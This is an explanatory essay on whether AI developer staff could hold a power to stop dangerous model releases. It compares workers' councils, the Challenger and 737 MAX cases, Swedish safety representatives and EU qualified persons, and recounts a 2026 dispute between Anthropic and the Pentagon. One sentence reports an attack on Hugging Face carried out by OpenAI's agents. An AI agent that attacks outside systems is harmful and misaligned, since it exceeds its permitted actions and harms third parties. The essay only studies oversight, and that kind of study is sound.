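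A third commenter replied that managers gain far more from a risky launch than ordinary workers do, while everyone shares the danger. This argument is less convincing at companies where many engineers own valuable shares. The staff warnings of 2026 suggest that many researchers are now very worried, but one Anthropic team leader wrote that senior employees were the most concerned. If that's true more widely, a council elected by the whole workforce could be less cautious than one elected by experienced researchers. German-style councils are elected by the whole workforce, including lawyers, salespeople and office staff.

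The third commenter also suggested an association of AI workers across companies, modelled on the atomic scientists who organised after the Second World War. It wouldn't need a majority at any one employer, and it could ask several developers to slow down together, so a careful company wouldn't have to stop alone. But the companies would have no legal duty to negotiate with it, and it couldn't block a release.

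## Why did councils that ran whole workplaces rarely last?

Some workers' councils have gone much further than a German works council and tried to run an entire workplace. They rarely lasted, mostly because they depended on money, laws or recognition that other people controlled. The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, whose workers own the business, are an exception. All these workers wanted to do much more than stop a dangerous product, so their history is better evidence of how a staff body loses power than of whether a narrow veto could work.

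### Russia's factory committees

After the February 1917 revolution overthrew the tsar, workers in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, elected committees in their factories. Smith writes in *Red Petrograd* that the committees monitored hiring and firing, found fuel and raw materials, and helped with food supplies and policing. Most workers seem to have voted. At the Parviainen works, turnout that August was 88%.

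The Bolsheviks took power in the autumn, and in November they gave the committees legal control over production, distribution, finance and sales. Employers had three days to object to a committee's decision but otherwise had to obey it. The committees also had practical power, because the state was weak and owners could not easily run a factory against an organised workforce.

Many owners preferred to shut down rather than accept workers' control. Petrograd's biggest business organisations agreed that if workers demanded control, "the enterprise must be closed". Committees that had only wanted to supervise management then had to replace it. The committee at the Nevskii shipyard asked for two voting seats on the company's board and the right to approve all payments. Management refused both. The committee tried to occupy the finance office, insisted on countersigning management's papers, and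 finally replaced the director. The government nationalised the yard in January 1918, two months after the dispute began.

Full takeovers were rare. Smith cites a count of 27 in Petrograd province between November 1917 and March 1918. Workers usually took over after management tried to close the factory. In the larger factories, they faced the same problems as the owners and could not solve them either. Workers at the bankrupt Nobel works declared it the property of the republic and sent four delegates to ask the government for wages. The government seems to have turned them down. The committees also needed engineers and accountants, many of whom opposed the new regime. When engineers at the Aivaz works went on strike, the committee and armed workers arrested them.

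The trade unions wanted to regulate industry themselves and accused the committees of caring only about their own factories. At a national union congress in January 1918, a Bolshevik delegate told the committees to pick whichever "form of suicide" would do the labour movement the most good. The congress voted to turn the committees into local branches of the unions.

That June the government nationalised all the major industries. The committees had campaigned for this, but they had expected workers to run the factories. One proposal would have let workers elect two-thirds of each factory's board. Lenin was outraged and helped to draft a replacement that gave them one-third. He wanted a single manager to run each factory, but Petrograd's workers resisted this, and in March 1920 boards still ran 69% of the city's larger factories.

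Historians disagree about whether the Bolshevik party or the economy destroyed Russia's factory committees. Brinton, a libertarian critic of the Bolsheviks, writes that the party took over the committees in stages. It first placed them under a council with many union representatives, then merged that council into a state economic body, and then pushed the committees into the unions. Workers' Liberty's *Factory committees after the Russian Revolution* (2012) cites the historian Remington, who found that party leaders opposed the committees' plans for self-management three times between October 1917 and January 1918.

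Smith puts more weight on economic collapse. Petrograd had depended on war orders, which stopped when Russia sought peace. Factory employment in the city fell from 351,000 in January 1917 to 149,000 in April 1918. By late February 1918 the bread ration was 50 grams a day. Many of the most committed activists left for the army or government posts, and some of the remaining committees ignored demands for new elections. Most committee members accepted stricter discipline because they saw no other way to restore production.

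Smith also has good evidence against the idea that Lenin planned to crush the committees from the start. The committees' leaders drafted a decree that dealt only with central planning, while Lenin wrote the version that gave workers power inside each factory. But Lenin's later intervention over board seats fits Brinton's account better. The collapse probably explains why the committees were too weak to resist, and the party's choices explain who took their powers. Sirianni (1985), in *Rethinking the Significance of Workers' Control in the Russian Revolution*, argues that the committees were well organised and could have contributed to Russia's development in the 1920s. This is plausible, but the government never gave them the chance to do so.

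### Turin's factory councils

Workers in Turin, the centre of Italy's car industry, built a similar movement in 1919. Small workplace committees already existed, but union officials chose the candidates. The Marxist writer Antonio Gramsci and his colleagues at the journal *L'Ordine Nuovo* encouraged workers to choose their own. According to Gramsci's *The Turin factory council movement* (1921), each work team elected a delegate, the delegates formed a council, and the council elected an executive committee. The councils aimed to supervise production and the company's finances, and sympathetic clerks and technicians gave them information about both.

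The councils' main source of power was their ability to stop work. Gramsci claims they could call 15,000 workers at the carmaker Fiat out on strike in five minutes. But neither the employers nor the union leadership recognised the councils.

In April 1920 the city's engineering workers struck for a month to defend the councils. During the last ten days, a general strike of about half a million people spread across the region. The strike failed after the government sent in large numbers of police and the national leaders of the unions and the Socialist Party refused to help. The party's newspaper would not print the strikers' manifesto.

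Gramsci took part in these events and had reason to blame rivals for the defeat. But MuseoTorino's account also attributes the Turin movement's isolation to divisions among socialists, both that spring and in September, when the movement tried again.

In September about half a million workers occupied factories across Italy. Turin's workers went furthest, according to Piu (2021) in *The 'Intense Ideological Activity' of the 1919-20 Turin Factory Council Movement*. They set up a committee to coordinate production, supply raw materials and exchange goods between factories. Within weeks the government had pressed employers into small concessions, and the workers returned to their jobs with modest pay rises. A recession began that autumn.

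Piu notes that historians still disagree about who organised the Turin occupation. Some call it spontaneous, while others credit the Socialist Party's local branch or the metalworkers' union. Piu thinks more than a year of meetings and newspaper articles had spread the idea of a city run by councils, so workers could put it into practice without direct orders. Writers also disagree about whether the occupied factories could have kept going.

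Running a factory takes credit, supplies and customers as well as workers, while a strike takes only workers. A safety veto is more like a strike, because the people who hold it only have to stop something. The Turin workers found stopping work much easier than running the factories, but even a very effective stoppage failed when no national organisation would support it.

### Yugoslavia's forty years of self-management

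Yugoslavia's councils lasted far longer, from 1950 until about 1990, because the government created them and there were few private owners to oppose them. *Self-Management in Yugoslavia* (1950), on the Marxists Internet Archive, reproduces the original law. Under that law, workers elected a council for one year and could recall it early, and the council elected a management board that it could dismiss. According to ZNetwork, a council had 15 to 120 members, who could serve at most two terms.

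The state kept much of the control. The management board answered to the authorities as well as to the council, and state-appointed directors held most of the power at first. The councils gained more later, but their power came from the law rather than from anything workers could withhold.

The traditional explanation for this generosity is that Yugoslavia's communists needed an ideology of their own after they broke with Stalin in 1948. *Workers' councils in the service of the market* (Unkovski-Korica, 2014) uses new archival evidence to argue that the leadership also had economic reasons. If so, it isn't surprising that later leaders changed the system when their economic plans changed.

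Workers in Yugoslav firms also decided less than the councils' forty years of legal existence suggests. *Democracy without empowerment* argues that the firms split into a "thinking tank" of managers and experts and a "working tank" of everyone else, and that by the 1980s self-management was an empty formality. Managers who understood the accounts often had the real authority. Part-time council members who soon have to step down are poorly placed to challenge managers who do the job for decades.

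Yugoslavia's system of worker self-management broke down during the debt crisis of the 1980s. At Borovo, a large Croatian maker of shoes and rubber goods, experts left, some to start their own companies, and the workers' organisations inside the firm argued over how to divide its debts and income. Radnička prava's *Who needs the enterprise?* explains that changes to company law in 1989 then made it possible to abolish self-management there. Yugoslavia broke up soon afterwards.

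Neither explanation for the system's end seems sufficient alone. If workers had truly controlled their firms, they might have fought harder to keep it. But even powerful councils would have struggled with the debt crisis, and no council could veto a change to the law that created it.

### The Lucas Aerospace plan

Engineers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft systems, tried to change what their company made, though they never ran it. This makes them more like an AI developer's technical staff than the other workers discussed here are. About half of Lucas's output was military. From 1969, shop stewards (elected union representatives) from its sites met as a "combine committee" to resist job losses. The committee represented 13,000 manual and office workers, according to International Socialism.

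The committee had no legal power and relied on its members' technical skill, public sympathy and a friendly minister. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) describes how the industry secretary, Tony Benn, met the stewards in 1974 and encouraged them to produce a plan. They published it in January 1976. It ran to about 200 pages and proposed 150 products, including kidney dialysis machines, heat pumps and a vehicle that could run on roads and railways.

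By then Benn had moved to another department. Lucas's managers defended military work and refused to recognise the committee. The committee's secretary, Ernie Scarbrow, complained that the company gave each site "small, disconnected pieces of information" so that the unions could not see its overall policy. The engineers knew how to design a heat pump, but they needed the company's plans and figures to show that making one would save jobs.

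Lucas would deal only with the recognised unions, not with the stewards' committee. Ministers referred the stewards to the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions and offered a three-way meeting if the Confederation asked for one. In April 1978 the Confederation said its constitution didn't allow it to recognise combine committees. The Confederation had its own talks with Lucas about jobs, and was pleased when the company announced a new factory near Liverpool. The Conservatives, who won the 1979 election, had no interest in the plan. Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the committee's leaders, in 1981.

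McLoughlin thinks the Labour government was protecting a defence industry that provided jobs and exports, and that it did not want to upset the unions. Others doubted that the plan made commercial sense. One minister warned that moving from military to civilian work would take about five years. Grahame Thompson, who reviewed a book on the plan for *Marxism Today*, saw no evidence that the new products would make money.

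These were reasonable doubts, but they don't explain why Lucas refused to discuss the plan with the people who wrote it. The company could have tested one or two products at little risk. An AI developer could treat its safety committee the same way if management has no duty to answer it. The committee would at least have a simpler case to make, since it wouldn't need to find a profitable replacement for the model it wanted to stop.

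### Why Mondragon survived and Fagor did not

Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, began with one small manufacturer in 1956. It now employs around 70,000 people in about 80 cooperatives. Members have one vote each, whatever their job or savings, and elect a governing council, which appoints the chief executive. A new member pays in roughly €15,000, often in instalments, and the cooperative keeps part of its profits in accounts that members usually can't empty until they leave.

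Member ownership solved a problem that had defeated the Petrograd committees, because no outside owner could close a cooperative to escape its workers' control. Members also had a reason to accept lower pay in bad years, since they would benefit from the recovery. Shared finance solved another of the committees' problems. In 1959 the founders started a credit union, Caja Laboral, which lent local people's savings to the cooperatives. The cooperatives also pooled some of their profits and could move workers from a struggling firm to a healthy one.

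But this did not save Fagor, the home-appliance maker that grew out of the original 1956 business. Fagor had borrowed heavily to expand abroad and bought the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005. Then Spain's housing market crashed, and Fagor's sales fell by about a third. The other cooperatives contributed hundreds of millions of euros to keep it in business. In October 2013 they refused to pay more, and Fagor filed for bankruptcy with debts of more than €800 million.

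The rest of the Mondragon group survived and found other jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's Basque members, though many lost the money they had invested. Thousands of Fagor's workers elsewhere, especially in foreign subsidiaries, were not members and had much less protection.

Fagor failed even though its members owned it. Ownership protected them from hostile investors but not from a bad market, and it didn't stop the company from taking large risks. Shared finance also gave the other cooperatives the power to decide when to let Fagor fail. That power was probably necessary, because unlimited support could have ruined them too.

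AI developers would find this model very hard to copy. If 5,000 employees each paid in €15,000, they would raise €75 million. Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 were about a thousand times larger. Staff could still own part of a developer, but outside investors would have to provide nearly all the money.

### How far AI researchers resemble these workers

The Russian case is the least useful guide to a modern company, because a revolution, a lost war and near-starvation would have threatened almost any institution. Yugoslavia's councils also operated in a one-party state, so their long life is weak evidence of what private investors would tolerate.

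AI researchers start with some advantages over the workers in these councils. They have much of the technical knowledge that the Petrograd committees had to get from hostile engineers. Rivals will hire them, whereas most of the workers had few other places to go. Using a veto would also take less money than running a company, although a long delay could still leave their employer short of cash.

However, AI researchers' pay and shares may make them less determined than the workers in Petrograd and at Lucas, who were trying to save their own jobs. A researcher who blocks a profitable model may lose money, and the main benefit goes to strangers. None of these councils had to ask its members for that kind of sacrifice, so their history doesn't show how often highly paid staff would make it.

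## Do staff powers to stop dangerous work hold in other industries?

Staff can keep the power to stop dangerous work if the work stays stopped during a dispute, someone outside the company settles the dispute quickly, and the law protects the person who stopped it. Sweden's workplace safety representatives have all three advantages, while the engineers who tried to delay the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had none.

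### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The night was going to be freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold and let hot gas escape. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C) and had suffered some of the worst damage so far. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

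NASA managers on the conference call attacked this reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. The company therefore had something close to a veto, but its engineers could not block a decision by their own managers. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and one told the vice-president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

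The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had not heard about the argument.

Contractors usually had to show that their equipment was safe before a launch, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and they didn't have the data. They had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with seals at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

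The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had grown used to damaged seals over several years and thought the engineers' case was too weak to justify a delay. In her account, they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If Vaughan is right, replacing them with more honest people might not have helped. A rule that no shuttle could fly outside the temperatures at which its seals had worked would have stopped the launch, regardless of who was more persuasive on the call.

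After McDonald and another engineer, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission what had happened, Thiokol moved them to lesser work. After members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly left the company.

### NASA's technical authority

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigation board found that the engineers once again had to prove that something was unsafe.

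The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own NASA's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. This was meant to stop a programme manager from controlling the budget and career of the person who might refuse an exception.

NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They report through their own chain of command and get no funding from the programmes they check. A programme needs their formal agreement to accept a remaining safety risk. If they refuse, the dispute goes up both chains of command and can reach the head of NASA.

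NASA's rules put staff who object in a much better position than Thiokol's engineers, because managers can't settle a dispute alone in a private meeting. However, a programme manager can "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues, as long as the manager tells the next level up. The person who makes the final decision also works for NASA and is responsible for delivering launches.

The arrangement had an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

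One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. But everyone involved knew about the objection, and the person who took the risk had to do so openly. The technical authority worked as a way of informing the decision-maker, but not as a veto.

NASA also had trouble keeping the roles apart. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the office that coordinated the agency's new Moon rocket and crew capsule. The GAO found that officials with technical authority there also had programme duties, and warned that concerns about cost and schedule could affect their judgment. It recommended that nobody hold both kinds of post. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by asking its head of safety to help meet a launch date.

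### The Swedish safety representative

In Sweden, an ordinary employee can stop work without a manager's agreement. Any workplace with at least five regular employees should have a safety representative. The local union usually appoints the representative, normally for three years. If there is no local union, the employees choose one themselves.

In Sweden, a safety representative can halt work that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health, according to *Suspension of work by safety representatives* from Arbetsmiljöverket, the country's workplace regulator. The person at risk can be an employee or an agency worker.

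Suppose a care home resident has attacked two staff members, but the home still schedules one person alone at night. The representative first asks the manager to add a second person. If the manager refuses, the representative can order the lone shifts to stop. The manager must remove the danger or ask the regulator to rule. The lone shifts stay suspended in the meantime, which gives the employer a reason to call the regulator quickly.

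The paper workers' union, Pappers, publishes a form for ordering a stop, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). On it, the representative describes the danger and its likely consequences, suggests any remedies, and records whether they spoke to management first and what management thought. A representative who fills this in properly will be in a better position than Thiokol's engineers were, because an inspector can read both sides of the argument.

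The law also protects the representative. *Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* bars employers from hindering a safety representative's work or worsening the representative's pay or conditions because of it. The representative doesn't have to pay for losses caused by a stop, even if the regulator later decides that work can resume. Representatives can appeal the regulator's decisions in an administrative court, according to a guide from Akavia (2025), a union for university graduates. Those at workplaces with a collective agreement get further protection under the law on union officials.

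Critics of a staff veto might expect people with this much protection to stop work all the time. The number of stops that employers referred to the regulator is small:

| Year | Stops referred to the regulator | Inspections in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

Sweden had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, so the 2025 figure is roughly one referred stop for every 860 of them. The true number of stops is higher, because an employer who accepts one doesn't need to involve the regulator. Representatives can also take a slower route, asking the employer to fix a problem and, if they don't like the answer, asking the regulator to intervene while work continues. They asked the regulator to intervene this way 469 times in 2025, about four times as often as employers referred a stop.

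Many referred stops end without a ruling. Arbetsmiljöverket says in its annual report for 2025 that it can often get the two sides to agree, and that it sometimes decides from documents and phone calls alone. The power therefore seems to work partly by making employers negotiate. The figures don't show how many stops were justified, but they contain little sign of widespread misuse.

A low number could also mean that representatives are afraid to act. *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), from the regulator Arbetsmiljöverket, examines why people avoid the job, using focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Union participants described a fear of falling out with managers and colleagues, and said that people in insecure jobs worried about losing them if they seemed troublesome. They also said representatives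 had too little time for the work. Employers' participants mostly disagreed about the time but agreed that possible conflict put people off. Legal protection evidently doesn't prevent the conflict that stopping colleagues' work can cause.

### Ontario's joint procedure

The Canadian province of Ontario normally requires a worker and a management representative to agree before they can stop work. Most workplaces with 20 or more workers must have a joint health and safety committee, with at least one specially trained "certified member" from each side.

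A certified member who sees a danger first asks a supervisor to investigate. If the danger remains, the member can ask a certified member from the other side to look at it. If both agree that the circumstances are dangerous, they can tell the employer to stop the work, and the employer must do so immediately. If they disagree, either can call in a government inspector.

The two members can stop work only if someone is breaking the province's safety law, the breach endangers a worker, and any delay in dealing with it would risk serious harm. These conditions make a mistaken stop unlikely, but they also prevent the members from stopping work over a new danger that no regulation covers yet.

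Ontario's government proposed letting a trained worker stop work alone. Employers objected, and the law that passed in 1990 required joint action. It kept an exception for employers with a poor record, which lets a tribunal allow a certified member to stop work alone at a site where the joint procedure isn't protecting workers. An employer can also accept this voluntarily.

An employer who thinks a certified member acted recklessly or in bad faith can complain to the tribunal, which can take away the member's certification. Employers may not punish workers for using their rights under the law, and in a dispute the employer generally has to prove that a dismissal was not a reprisal. There seem to be few public figures on how often certified members stop work, so it is hard to say whether the need for agreement prevents many justified stops.

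Ontario's workers also have the right to refuse work they have reason to believe is dangerous. This protects the worker who refuses, but it would do much less at an AI developer, where a tester who refused to work on a model would be safe but the company could still sell it.

### The person who signs for every batch of medicine

European medicine makers have worked since the 1970s under a rule like the one at the imaginary developer whose testers must sign before any launch. A company licensed to manufacture medicines in the EU must always have at least one "qualified person", with a university education in a suitable subject, such as pharmacy or chemistry, and practical experience in testing medicines. No batch can go on sale until a qualified person certifies that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's official approval.

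Suppose a test finds slightly too much of an impurity in a batch of 200,000 tablets. The batch stays in quarantine while staff investigate. If the company can show that the result was a laboratory error, the qualified person may certify the batch. If the impurity really is above the approved limit, the qualified person can't certify the batch, even if the sales director thinks it's harmless and hospitals are waiting. The company can destroy the batch or ask the regulator for an exception, but it can't ask a more lenient manager to sign instead.

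Because the rule requires consent, nothing leaves the factory if the qualified person is on holiday and has no qualified replacement. A company that dismissed a qualified person for refusing consent would need another one before it could sell anything, and the regulator would learn about the change.

The qualified person is still usually an employee, and European medicines law does not give them the special protection against dismissal that Swedish representatives have. But they have a strong personal reason to refuse a manager's pressure, because giving in may end their career. National authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects these duties, and depending on the country, that person may also face professional discipline or prosecution.

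Nobody seems to collect figures on how often qualified persons refuse a batch or how often managers press them to sign. Rejected batches are a normal part of making medicines, and most refusals probably go unchallenged because a failed test is hard to dispute.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

US aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. At Boeing, these employees check designs and test results and confirm on the FAA's behalf that they meet safety rules. On paper, their power is similar to the qualified person's, because Boeing can't get an aircraft certified without their approval or the FAA's.

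The FAA's representatives at Boeing depend on the company for their pay and promotion. The FAA used to appoint each representative, who dealt directly with the agency. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the representatives, and the FAA supervised their unit as a whole.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensors caused flight-control software to push the planes' noses down repeatedly. In its 2020 report on the crashes, a US House committee described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the company's representatives who responded felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that several representatives knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. They did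 not tell the FAA about the test and were not required to.

Many of the people who answered the survey were formally independent but didn't feel independent. The survey can't show that pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe design, and those who answered may not have been typical. Boeing was working on the MAX at the time and competing hard with Airbus.

Congress changed the rules in 2020, so the FAA now approves the people Boeing chooses for the unit, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a fine. In 2024 an expert panel that Congress had asked for found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, especially through pay and through the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn.

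### What the stronger powers share

The table compares the arrangements by what happens when the holder and management disagree.

| Holder | While they disagree | Who settles it | Protection for the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Managers could recommend launch | Thiokol's managers | None in practice |
| NASA's technical authorities | A programme may proceed at risk | NASA's senior leaders | Separate funding and reporting line |
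| Swedish safety representative | Work stays stopped | The regulator | Ban on reprisals; no liability for losses |
| Ontario's certified members | Work stops only if both agree | A government inspector | Ban on reprisals |
| EU qualified person | The batch stays in quarantine | The qualified person, subject to the regulator | Little special protection, but personal duties |
| Boeing's representatives before 2020 | No approval without them or the FAA | The FAA, if it knew | Weak |

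Making a stop the default is probably the most useful of these features, because the employer then bears the consequences of delay. Boeing's experience shows that it isn't enough. The company couldn't certify an aircraft without approval, so people who wanted to avoid delay had a reason to pressure whoever gave it. Staff who give approval will need stronger protection when the company depends more heavily on it.

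An outside judge helps both sides, because the Swedish representative doesn't have to persuade the boss and the employer doesn't have to put up with a mistaken stoppage for long. German works councils have a similar arrangement for decisions that need their consent. Without such a judge, a company must either let managers override a refusal or let one employee block the work indefinitely, and most companies will choose the first.

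### David Robinson's nuclear comparison

In October 2026 David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, called for AI developers to borrow from industries like these. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he led the team's transparency work and the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. He argued that this approach becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable, and gave the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example.

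Robinson wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*). "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

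Redundancy means that several safeguards have to fail before anyone gets hurt. A staff veto adds only one safeguard, and a weak one if its holder relies on the same tests as everyone else. Robinson, who told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken", also thought that new rules and laws would not be enough (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The Challenger and 737 MAX cases support him on this, because Thiokol and Boeing both had formal safety procedures, and people who wanted to stay on schedule got around them.

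Outside regulators can give way to commercial pressure too. In late 2001 the US nuclear regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could check for cracks. The owner argued for more time, and the regulator let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator's own inspector general concluded that the decision to wait was largely driven by a wish to spare the owner money.

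### How well does the comparison fit an AI release?

The most obvious difference is that an AI model's danger is harder to measure than a tablet's purity. A qualified person compares the tablet's test result with a limit a regulator has already approved. No such limit exists for most AI risks. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An outside judge would have no agreed test for deciding whether a model was under control.

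This difference is smaller than it looks. The most common reasons for stops in Sweden in 2025 were threats and violence, and problems with indoor environments. An inspector can't measure the chance that a care home resident will attack someone next week, and has to judge it from past incidents and the staffing plan. And some AI risks are fairly easy to test. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. A staff member with a right to stop that launch could have pointed to a failed test, much as a qualified person does.

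The length of a stop is a bigger problem. A care home can add a second person to the night shift within a day. Making an AI model safe enough may take months, and nobody may know in advance whether it's possible. If a delay costs a developer $20 million a day, to use an invented figure, a three-day stop costs $60 million and a four-month stop costs about $2.4 billion. Many companies would put up with the three-day stop, but a company facing the four-month one would have good reason to challenge it in court, replace the person who ordered it or lobby to change the law.

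The outside judge would also need more time than a Swedish inspector, who can visit the workplace and talk to both sides. An AI inspector might need weeks of access to a model to check a disputed result. The inspector could still rule quickly on narrower questions, such as whether the developer had run the tests it promised or installed a required safeguard. Thiokol's engineers could have won on such a question, since nobody had shown that the seals worked in freezing weather.

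Practice at refusing also matters. A qualified person may decide on hundreds of batches a year, so a refusal is routine and rarely threatens the whole company. A leading AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and refusing one could upset investors, customers and most of the staff. The holder of an AI veto would therefore get little practice at saying no before a high-stakes case. Smaller decisions, such as whether to continue a risky test or give an agent internet access, come up much more often and are closer to those Swedish representatives make.

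Finally, the Swedish and Ontario powers protect people at work. The representative is often a colleague of the person in danger and may be in danger too. The people most at risk from an AI release are mostly strangers outside the company, who can't ask its staff to stop. Under the current laws, a safety representative at a developer's Stockholm office could halt work near exposed wiring in the server room, but would find it very hard to use the same power to halt a model launch.

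## Can governments break an internal veto, or protect it?

A government can penalize a developer heavily enough to deter it from using a safety veto, and it can also stop a release itself. In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use, and later restricted access to its newest models. Laws in California and Europe protect some staff who report a danger, but don't give staff the right to block a model.

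### Ways to put pressure on a developer

If a developer's safety committee refuses to let the military use a new model, the government's simplest response is to cancel the contract and buy from someone else. A procurement ban goes further because it can also stop other contractors from using the developer's products in government work. A defence supplier that has built the model into its software then has to remove it.

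The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It isn't clear whether the president could use it to make a developer remove safety limits or train a model that its staff refuse to build. The government can instead use export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to hold back a model that the developer wants to release.

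Officials can also bargain informally. They can ask for a delay or hint at a future contract, and a company that wants good relations may agree without a legal order.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms already let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

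In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

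Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

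Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal supply chain risk designation, dated March 3, was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

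Anthropic told the court that the full measures under the ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. More than 100 business customers also contacted the company with concerns. Its refusal did not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as other contractors had continued Project Maven after Google left.

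### Two laws and two courts

The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had invoked two laws. The challenge under the narrower law, which covers sensitive defence systems, went to a federal district court in California. The other, a 2018 law on federal procurement, sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. Lin found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The narrower law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not change or shut down a model that the military had already installed. Lin also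 noted that Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo of March 2, then emailed Amodei two days later to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

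On September 25 the same court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it decided how each new version of Claude behaved, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

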